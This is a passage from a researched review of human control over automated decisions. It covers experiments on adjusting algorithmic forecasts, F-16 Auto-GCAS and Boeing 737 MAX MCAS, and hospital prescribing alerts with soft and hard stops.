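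An earlier working paper, also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, makes the stronger claim that being able to adjust a model makes people more tolerant of errors. It reports that only the people who could not adjust the model became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning how they had done. The published version leaves this analysis out of the main text. Before feedback, participants had rated only their own method, but afterwards they rated it alongside two alternatives. Participants with the fixed model then saw for the first time that they could have adjusted it, and this may have disappointed them as much as the errors did.

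### Whether the forecasts improved

Participants who could choose an adjustable model made more accurate forecasts in the first two studies than those who could choose only a fixed one. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to greater use of the model, since people who could not change it were no worse at forecasting. The third study makes it possible to see what the adjustments themselves contributed. These are the average errors in its second round:

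| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

Limited adjustments made no significant difference to accuracy, and people who adjusted freely did worse than those who used the model's forecasts unchanged. Participants chose their own methods, so these groups may have differed in skill or care. However, the researchers randomly assigned participants to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and the group offered limited adjustment made smaller errors overall.

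The benefit of being able to adjust can be estimated by combining the two online studies. If a share u of people use the model with average error m, and the rest forecast alone with average error h, the overall average error is

um + (1 − u)h

When people cannot adjust the model's forecasts, 47% use it and the average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5. When they can adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% use it and the average error is 0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5, or about 19.8. If everyone had to use the model unchanged, the average error would be 18.2. Allowing limited adjustment therefore removes about half of the extra error that comes from letting people choose whether to use a fixed model. This estimate assumes that people who switch to the model would otherwise have forecast as badly as those who rejected it.

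A second calculation shows why a limit protects accuracy. Let e be the typical size of the model's error, d the typical size of a person's adjustment, and r the correlation between her adjustments and the corrections the forecasts needed. If errors and adjustments both average out to zero, the mean squared error after adjustment is

e² + d² − 2red

so adjusting helps only if r is greater than d/(2e). Suppose that e is 20. Someone who typically moves forecasts by 10 percentiles needs a correlation above 0.25 to improve them, while someone who moves them by 2 needs only 0.05. If her adjustments are unrelated to the errors, moving forecasts by 10 raises the typical error from 20 to 22.4, but moving them by 2 raises it only to 20.1. Small adjustments do little harm even when the person has no idea which forecasts are wrong.

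In the fourth study in Dietvorst and colleagues' working paper, 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model they could use was off by 4.3 ranks on average. The share who chose it rose from 47% when they could not change its forecasts to 75% when they could move each one by up to 5 ranks, and to 77% when they could replace 10 of the 20. But people who could replace 10 forecasts were no more accurate overall than people who could replace none, partly because those who used the model changed its forecasts so much.

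Limiting how much users can adjust a forecast is a poor idea when they know something important that the model does not. The working paper cites research by Fildes and colleagues in supply-chain companies, which found that experts' large adjustments to sales forecasts reduced error but their many small ones did not. A forecaster who has heard about next month's promotion, for example, needs to make a large change. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had only the nine facts that the model used.

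### Choosing the algorithm and seeing how it works

Users can also have a say in how a model is built. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) distinguish outcome control (control over how a model's predictions are used in a decision) from process control (control over the inputs and the algorithm used to train the model). They recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific to repeat a study of outcome control and run new tests of process control.

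Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not. People with both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one. This fits the earlier finding that a little control is about as attractive as a lot. However, the replication of outcome control only partly confirmed the original results. A workshop version of the work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), also discusses the difficulty of replicating this kind of experiment with online workers. The original results had already varied somewhat with who took part, as 32% of laboratory participants accepted the fixed model, compared with 47% of online participants.

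Letting users choose the forecasting model may also reduce later adjustments. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes research in which users given this choice were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments afterwards. They did not always pick the best model but were often good at avoiding the worst. A single choice of model might therefore do less damage than a long series of adjustments.

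Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked whether people would still want to adjust a model if they could see how it worked. Their 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. An average of 190 bikes were rented per hour, and the model was off by about 80. Half of the participants saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's prediction.

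People were again more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its predictions. Of those who could move each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not change the predictions. The graphs made little difference. The model was chosen by 63.9% of people who saw them and 60.2% of those who did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

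Bohlen and colleagues can't rule out a small benefit from transparency. They calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Participants also saw the graphs before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model, so they may not have studied them closely. Unlike adjusting a prediction, which changes the result directly, a graph helps only people who make the effort to understand it.

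The groups that used the model more also made more accurate forecasts. The average error was 128 bikes in the group that could not change the model, 110 in the group with the 50-bike limit and 100 in the group that could adjust freely. The difference between the last two groups was not significant, and they are not quite comparable because everyone who could adjust freely saw the model's predictions, while a quarter of the people with the 50-bike limit chose to work without the model.

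None of the three groups matched the model's usual error of about 80, but 68 individuals did better than the model, and all but one of them had access to its predictions. At most 165 participants could see and adjust the predictions, so if those 67 people were all in this group, roughly four in ten of its members improved on the model. Some people evidently made useful corrections, though with only 20 predictions, some of the successes will be due to chance. On average, the others must have lost more accuracy than these people gained.

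### Correcting the wrong forecasts

An organisation that lets people overrule an algorithm usually hopes they will catch its worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, using the same maths-score task. Participants chose to receive forecasts from either the model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. The chosen forecast automatically became the participant's answer in one group, while participants in the other group could change it as much as they liked.

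In Sele and Chugunova's study, people chose the model over another person 66% of the time even when they could not adjust the forecast. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 points, much less than the 21 to 44 points in the experiments by Dietvorst and Bohlen and their colleagues. But Sele and Chugunova's participants had to choose one of the two sources and could not forecast alone, so the 7-point rise does not show how many more people would give up their own judgement for an adjustable model.

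Like Schaap and Bosse's experiments, the high starting figure raises doubts about algorithm aversion. People may be averse to algorithms mainly when the alternative is their own judgement, or after they have seen the algorithm fail. Sele and Chugunova gave participants no feedback on accuracy during the task.

People who could adjust the forecasts rated their confidence in their final answers at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 in the other group. But their answers were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4, so the confidence they gained from being able to intervene was poorly calibrated.

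Participants changed 63% of the forecasts, and the average change was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged forecasts as zero. Sele and Chugunova classed the least accurate quarter of forecasts, those off by at least 26 percentiles, as large errors. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles when the error was large and 11.3 when it was smaller. By the override arithmetic set out earlier, someone who corrects at random would intervene equally often in both cases, so these participants were slightly worse than chance at choosing which forecasts to correct.

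This may reflect the information participants had more than their attention. A model that uses the nine facts well will make large errors mainly for students whose scores are unusual for their profile, and a person who saw only the same facts could not tell which students those were. Participants were also less likely to change very high or very low forecasts, although Sele and Chugunova do not establish whether this explains how participants responded to large errors.

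The small difference between 60% and 64% also rests on few cases. All participants saw the same 20 students, and the forecasts for each student varied little, so the large errors came from about five students. Something else about those five may have discouraged people from intervening. The experiment gives good evidence that people failed to single out large errors in this task, but weaker evidence that they generally avoid correcting such errors. People with information the model lacks may do better, and researchers have used child-welfare screening records to examine this possibility.

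Sele and Chugunova also compared forecasts from sources that participants had chosen with forecasts from sources imposed on them. Participants who could adjust forecasts knew there was a 40% chance that their forecasts would come from the source they had not chosen. They changed 65% of forecasts from an imposed source and 62% from a chosen one, but this difference disappeared in some analyses. The size of their changes and the accuracy of their answers did not differ between the two. Whether people had chosen the source seems to have mattered little as long as they could alter each forecast.

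### Corrective feedback and trust

Some systems ask users to correct errors so that the system can learn from them. This gives users a form of control, but they also have to spend time on the system's mistakes. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on how correcting errors affects trust. The experiments follow up an earlier one by the same researchers, in which people who corrected a system's errors trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy.

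The earlier experiment and the first new one used the same task. People reviewed 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong. Others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. In the earlier experiment, the people who made these corrections also believed that the system was learning from them, so either making corrections or holding this belief could have lowered their trust.

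The new experiment separated the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the system would learn. It added people who made corrections without being told that the system would learn, and people who only marked results but thought it would. There were 107 participants, including those from the matching groups in the earlier experiment. The system was right 80% of the time throughout and never learned. Believing that it did had no significant effect on how people rated it. Those who made corrections were more likely to think that the system had got worse over time. They also tended to give lower estimates of its accuracy, though this difference fell just short of significance.

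Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that corrective feedback lowered trust, but their detailed results show no significant difference in trust ratings. The claim therefore depends on the earlier experiment, and the evidence for it weakened when the researchers added participants and separated the two explanations. Redrawing a box may make an error more memorable to people without much reducing their trust in the system.

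In the other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, a system classified passages as coming from history or computer science textbooks and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some people could replace these with words they considered more relevant, but this had no significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so people feel they are teaching the system how they think, while redrawing a box just corrects its mistakes. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in length, difficulty and whether the system's output came with an explanation.

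A forecaster who changed a number changed the answer that determined her pay, but people who redrew boxes or replaced words gained nothing from their corrections. Although they judged every result themselves, on average people who reviewed faces thought the system was becoming less accurate, and people who reviewed text thought it was becoming more accurate. In both tasks, it was right 80% of the time throughout.

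## Aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

Unlike someone adjusting a forecast, a pilot whose jet is about to hit the ground has only seconds to act and may be unconscious, so engineers have built some aircraft systems that take control without the pilot's approval. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) has saved at least a dozen pilots. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Pilots had ways to stop both systems, so the existence of an override cannot explain why one earned trust and the other did not.

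### How Auto-GCAS times a recovery

Auto-GCAS is meant to prevent pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which usually happens when they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its flight path, and compares that path with a profile of the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, at the last moment the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

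In 1997, engineers used flight tests to define "the last moment". Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The engineers used these ratings to tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. They concluded that pilots would consider a recovery needless if it began more than about 1.5 seconds before the last point at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. They called this window the nuisance budget, and any errors in the map, the position sensors and the model of the aircraft's pull-up had to fit within it.

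Earlier work had used height above the ground as the trigger, and a simplified calculation shows why time works better. If the wings are already level and the speed v stays constant, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is

h = (v²/g) ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the strength of the pull (here 5) and θ is the angle of the dive. At 250 metres per second, a jet loses about 210 metres pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 750 metres pulling out of a 60-degree dive. With 1.5 seconds of descent added, the recovery should start at roughly 400 metres in the first case and 1,075 metres in the second. A system that always stepped in at 1,075 metres would handle both dives, but it would take over far too early in the shallow one and make low flying impossible.

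### What the pilot can refuse

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off during operations. If it is on, two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the automatic recovery begins. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up first, so that the system does not intervene.

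The pilot can override a recovery after it starts, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, although the company does not say which control does this. Pilots can also add to the manoeuvre. In one rescue that Lockheed Martin describes, a student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder than the system was.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, Auto-GCAS falls between level 6, which allows a veto, and level 7, which does not. The chevrons signal the recovery, but the pilot has very little time to veto it. Vogl and colleagues tested forced handovers with Army aviators in a simulator. Those handovers were stricter in one way, because the pilots could not reverse them, but they happened during ordinary work rather than in the last seconds before a crash.

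A system that needed the pilot's approval could not save a pilot who had lost consciousness. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor kept calling "recover" over the radio, but the student could not hear him. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) rolled it upright and pulled it into a climb with less than four seconds to spare.

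*How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) discusses the long delay in fielding Auto-GCAS alongside a 2015 crash in which the crew had to start the automation themselves. A Black Hawk helicopter took off into fog at night, and its crew became disoriented. They set up the automatic hover but did not engage it until far too late, and 11 people died. The paper treats the crash as a case of distrust, but it could equally be a case of confusion, since a disoriented crew may trust the automation and still not engage it in time.

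### Needless activations as the chief threat

The designers of Auto-GCAS required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. According to Shapiro, the first requirement forbids manoeuvres that exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, and the second requires the system to stay in the background while pilots fly low, fight or keep close formation. Ranking collision avoidance last can still help prevent crashes, because a pilot who finds the system a nuisance can switch it off.

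Niedober and colleagues report that terrain warning systems, which alert pilots but don't take control, had greatly reduced crashes into terrain. But the systems produced so many needless warnings that some pilots turned them off.

The share of crashes a system prevents overall is the share it prevents when on multiplied by the share of flying time pilots keep it on, provided the danger is the same whether it is on or off. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the first figure at 98%. If pilots switched the system off for a tenth of their flying time, it would prevent about 88% of crashes overall. If a more cautious version acted earlier and prevented 99.9% of crashes when on, but annoyed pilots into switching it off for a fifth of their flying time, it would prevent only about 80% overall.

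Pilots are also far more likely to see a needless activation than a rescue, because the danger is so rare. In a hypothetical example, a pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flying hours, and the system intervenes needlessly once in 1,000. Over a career of 2,000 hours, she can expect two needless interventions and has about a one in 50 chance of ever needing a real one. Her own experience of the system would therefore mostly lead her to distrust it, even if it never missed a genuine emergency.

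Tests gave engineers good reason to think the recovery itself worked. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights, with no failures. If those trials were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.2%. But test pilots set up most such recoveries on purpose, so the figure is little help in estimating how often the system would take control needlessly during ordinary flying.

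### What the test pilots and engineers said

Brill and colleagues describe fierce resistance from pilots during the development of Auto-GCAS, which began in the early 1980s. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some people in the Air Force believed that crashing into the ground "weeds out the weak". They used questionnaires, interviews and observation to study 15 test pilots, all of whom had flown with Auto-GCAS at least once.

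Lyons and colleagues analysed the same interviews and found that these pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots said it did not step in sooner than they would have acted themselves. They also trusted it because it had performed reliably in tests, because the chevrons let them see a recovery coming, and because the roll and pull was the manoeuvre they had learned in training.

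Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots for the highest level of automation they would accept in Auto-GCAS, and 64% chose level 7. The pilots with the least experience of the system chose the lowest levels. Niedober and colleagues asked the same question of 15 engineers who had worked on the system. For themselves, 80% chose level 7, but only 46% predicted that pilots would choose it. The engineers seem to have slightly underestimated how much control pilots would give up.

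Eleven of the test pilots also drew a graph of how their trust had changed relative to the system's capability. Most started by trusting the system less than its capability deserved and ended only slightly below the line where trust matches capability. They regarded some suspicion of new equipment as part of the job. Because the pilots estimated both trust and capability themselves, the graph can show only that their trust was well calibrated to their own opinion of the system, which may have been wrong.

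Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped develop the system may have judged it too favourably. Even so, a few of them worried about overtrust. Three of the 15 thought having Auto-GCAS would change the way pilots fly, and one said he felt more comfortable flying lower with it. That would be misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, since the system is meant only as a last resort.

The same worry lay behind a dispute about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Pilots who tested the system during development tended to want them off, because a pilot could use them to judge how close to the ground she dared to go. Pilots who tested it for operational use tended to want them on, so that a pilot could recover by hand before the system took over.

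There was also a hint of disuse. Many of the pilots thought Auto-GCAS would benefit their colleagues but mentioned no benefit to themselves, even though nearly all of them knew someone who had died in this kind of crash. Pilots who are sure they will never need the system have little reason to tolerate its faults.

### Trust in the squadrons

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to operational F-16s in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes how Air Force researchers then planned a four-year study of the squadrons, with base visits and a large survey.

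Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, analysed survey answers from 142 operational F-16 pilots, collected soon after Auto-GCAS was introduced. The model links people's use of a technology to how useful and how easy to use they find it. Richardson concluded that it was a valid way to study pilots' acceptance of highly automated systems. There was a moderate positive correlation between how easy pilots found Auto-GCAS to use and how useful they found it. Only about 12% of the pilots had experienced an activation by then, so most were judging the system without having seen it act.

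In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the study's first year and found that they generally accepted and trusted the system, though, like the test pilots, they kept a healthy scepticism. When something went wrong, the pilots tended to blame the hardware, which protected their trust in the system as a whole. They also said that activations had not damaged the system's reputation, which Ho and colleagues had not expected. The designers may have worried too much about needless activations, or their precautions may have worked.

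These studies document pilots' trust in the system better than their use of it. The interviews recorded what test pilots thought of the system but not how often squadrons flew with it switched off, and Richardson's measure of use came from a questionnaire. Lyons and colleagues considered pilots' ability to switch the system off one of the main reasons to study trust. Without a record of when pilots did so, no one can tell whether those who expressed more trust left it on more, or whether they switched it off at sensible moments.

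### Stories of lives saved

Few pilots had experienced an activation, so much of what the others knew came from stories, some of which did harm. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, but none of the aircraft that had crashed had it installed. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with a different system.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto-GCAS saved two pilots within four months of reaching the squadrons, while two other F-16 pilots died in crashes into terrain in the last two months of 2014. Lachance reports that the researchers working to improve trust in such systems hoped to see more articles like one about an F-16 saved over Syria. In September 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) drew attention to a cockpit video of the fourth confirmed save. Popular Science later covered two pilots who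 had passed out over Nevada about six months apart. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how test pilots and engineers met one survivor, a trainee from an allied country.

In the field interviews, pilots gave the lives saved as a reason for their trust, which suggests that such stories increased it. The stories are true, but they are a biased sample because a needless pull-up on a training flight does not make the news. Someone who knows only the rescues has good evidence that the system can save a pilot but almost none about how often it interferes needlessly.

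Published counts differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the highest count, 15 aircraft, by adding three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. The system remains in service, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes work to expand and upgrade it.

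### MCAS and its single sensor

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to lift the nose when it was already high. The system lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two vanes that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

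Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the vane MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore kept pushing the nose down as if the aircraft were close to stalling. Each push could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. The pilot could counter a push with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them.

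The crew had several ways to stop this, but each had a drawback.

| Action | Effect on MCAS | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling back on the control column | None, though it stopped other automatic nose-down trim | The pilot had to hold the nose up against a growing force |
| Pressing the electric trim switches | Stopped it and could undo its push | It could start again after five seconds |
| Flipping the trim cutout switches | Stopped it completely | It also disabled electric trim, leaving a wheel that was hard to turn by hand at high speed |
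| Extending the flaps | Stopped it while the flaps were out | Pilots' manuals did not explain this |

The day before, another Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. With the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they flipped the cutout switches and reached their destination. They did not record that step in the aircraft's log, so the next crew did not learn of it. The captain of Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches, which worked each time but did not stop the system from activating again. He then handed the controls to his first officer, whose corrections were too brief to keep the nose up.

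### Why the crews struggled

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if the system acted wrongly, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they trained for, and follow the usual procedure. A 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator without the other alerts that a faulty vane would set off. In both accidents, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. MCAS also moved the stabiliser intermittently, whereas a runaway stabiliser normally moves continuously.

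Boeing had some warning of the problem. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how to recognise the fault and to use the cutout switches. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 still crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew flipped the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast, with the engines near take-off power, that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They seem to have restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more before the crash.

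Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the aircraft down but objected that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to how the crew had handled the speed and the emergency. Both can be right, because the override worked as Boeing had designed it but also required the crew to turn the trim wheel, which they could manage only if they had kept their speed down. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the crew recognised the machine's error but had little chance of repairing it.

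### The redesign

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after changes to the software, manuals and pilot training, which must now include simulator practice. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack vanes and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

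The limit on the system's authority matters most for the pilot's ability to override it. She can now keep control by pulling back on the control column, as any pilot would when the nose drops, even if she doesn't know why it is dropping. Under the old design, she had to identify the fault before she could stop the system permanently.

The official investigations did not measure trust. Before the first crash, most 737 MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed, so they could hardly have trusted or distrusted it. They trusted the aircraft and the company that built it. Afterwards, some were angry that they had not been told. At a recorded meeting in November 2018, members of the American Airlines pilots' union told Boeing representatives that pilots deserved to know what was on their aircraft.

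### Disclosure, reliability and the power to override

Auto-GCAS and MCAS differ in too many ways to tell which difference affects trust by comparing only those two. Terrain warning systems are a useful third case. Pilots knew about them and could always ignore them, but some still turned them off because of needless warnings.

| | Terrain warnings | Auto-GCAS | MCAS before the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
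| Did pilots know about it? | Yes | Yes, and a display cue showed it coming | Not from their manuals |
| Did it act needlessly? | Often enough to annoy pilots | Rarely, by design | Repeatedly, if one vane failed |
| Could pilots refuse it? | Yes, easily | Yes, mainly by acting first or switching it off | Yes, but only one method was lasting and practical |

Auto-GCAS takes more control from pilots than the warnings do, but the pilots in the studies still trusted it. Pilots knew about both systems and could refuse both, so the most likely reason is that Auto-GCAS had fewer false alarms. Being free to ignore the warnings did not make up for theirs. But Auto-GCAS also protects an unconscious pilot, which a warning cannot do, and that benefit may have made pilots more willing to tolerate its intrusions.

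The effect of disclosure is harder to isolate. The Ethiopian crew had the same software and switches as the Lion Air crews, plus instructions that those crews lacked, but knowing which switch to use was not enough to save the aircraft. The Lion Air crew that flew the day before the crash had landed safely without the instructions. The two accidents also differed in speed, in how the vane failed and in how the pilots responded, so they do not prove that disclosure made no difference. Disclosure may matter more to trust than to survival, because concealment gave pilots a reason to doubt Boeing that better software could not remove.

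The effect of being able to override a system depends on how much the pilot has to work out first. An F-16 pilot who sees the chevrons closing only needs to pull up, as she would anyway. A 737 MAX pilot had to identify one fault among several alarms, recall the right switches and turn a heavy wheel while the aircraft gained speed.

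## Hospital alerts that doctors can or cannot dismiss

Hospital doctors can dismiss most warnings from the software that checks their prescriptions. Unlike pilots, who could switch off a terrain warning that annoyed them, doctors usually cannot switch the software off.

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record, including allergies, test results and other drugs, and against rules about doses and dangerous combinations. If the order breaks a rule, an alert appears. A soft stop is a warning that the doctor can dismiss and continue with the order. A hard stop blocks the order, although some let the doctor continue after a further step, such as consulting a pharmacist, as *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains.

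*Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses a broader definition of a hard stop, counting any alert that demands a response. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested such an alert for prescriptions that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with anti-inflammatory painkillers. But a doctor who can answer an alert and then place the same order can still refuse its advice, so the alert works as a soft stop.

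In most automated systems with a veto, a person can block the computer's decision. With a hard stop, an alert the doctor cannot dismiss, the computer blocks the doctor's decision instead. Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation has no level for this arrangement.

### How often doctors dismiss warnings

Medical researchers call any dismissal of an alert an override, even though the doctor is only refusing advice. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Doctors in these studies dismissed between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts on average. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians checked patients' records to judge whether the dismissals were appropriate.

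| Type of alert | Share of dismissals judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |

The true range is wider, since one study in the review found that only 12% of dismissals of kidney alerts were appropriate. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave for dismissing an alert, and reviewers often accepted it, but a doctor who selects it may not go on to monitor the patient.

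A newer review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), covers only drug interaction alerts. It reports an overall dismissal rate of 79.8%. The share of dismissals judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes.

### How false alarms weaken true ones

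In two Saudi hospitals, decision support software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Doctors dismissed 95% of inpatient and outpatient alerts combined. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that 28 of 382 reviewed alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system was probably higher.

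If few alerts matter, a doctor who dismisses them unread saves time and usually does no harm. The habit then carries over to the alerts that do matter, a problem researchers call alert fatigue.

A doctor can ignore most relevant alerts even when reviewers judge nearly all her dismissals appropriate. Suppose that 7.3% of alerts are relevant, and that she dismisses 90% of the irrelevant ones and 70% of the relevant ones. Reviewers would find 94% of her dismissals appropriate. If half of the alerts were relevant and she dismissed the same percentage of each kind, the figure would drop to 56%. Because the share of appropriate dismissals depends heavily on the quality of the alerts, it is a poor guide to how well doctors tell good warnings from bad.

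A high dismissal rate does not prove alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure it. They argue that doctors with alert fatigue would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate dismissals but not the most dismissals overall, so doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions rather than become fatigued. Ray and colleagues recommend identifying fatigue by a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known starting level.

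### A trial of a nearly hard stop

Strom's team also ran a trial, published in 2010, of an alert that doctors could not simply dismiss. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how it worked. Patients who take warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (TMP/Sulfa) are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some kept doing it.

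From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all resident physicians, to the new alert or to the usual phone call. The alert was a nearly hard stop. It blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need", but clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering on the screen that they were prescribing the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia.

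| | Nearly hard stop | Usual phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The share of alerts followed by a reorder fell by about half, from 86.5% to 43%. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the alert were 88% less likely to reorder, but that is the reduction in the odds.

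Ten minutes may also have been too short to judge the phone calls fairly, since a pharmacist might not have called by then. Cases in which a clinician got the antibiotic released by phone may have counted as successes for the alert.

The desired response was most common in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians who triggered the alert did so only three or four times on average, so the frequency of this alert is unlikely to explain the decline. They may have learned to work around it or been tired of alerts in general.

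The university's ethics board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. After about six months, the same board stopped the trial because of what had happened to four patients in the alert group:

- One waited three days for TMP/Sulfa.
- One, who was critically ill, did not get the preventive TMP/Sulfa they needed.
- Two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

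Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reported that none of the four was harmed. Doctors often give TMP/Sulfa to prevent *Pneumocystis* infection, so the second patient may have qualified for the exemption on the screen.

### Later reviews and workarounds

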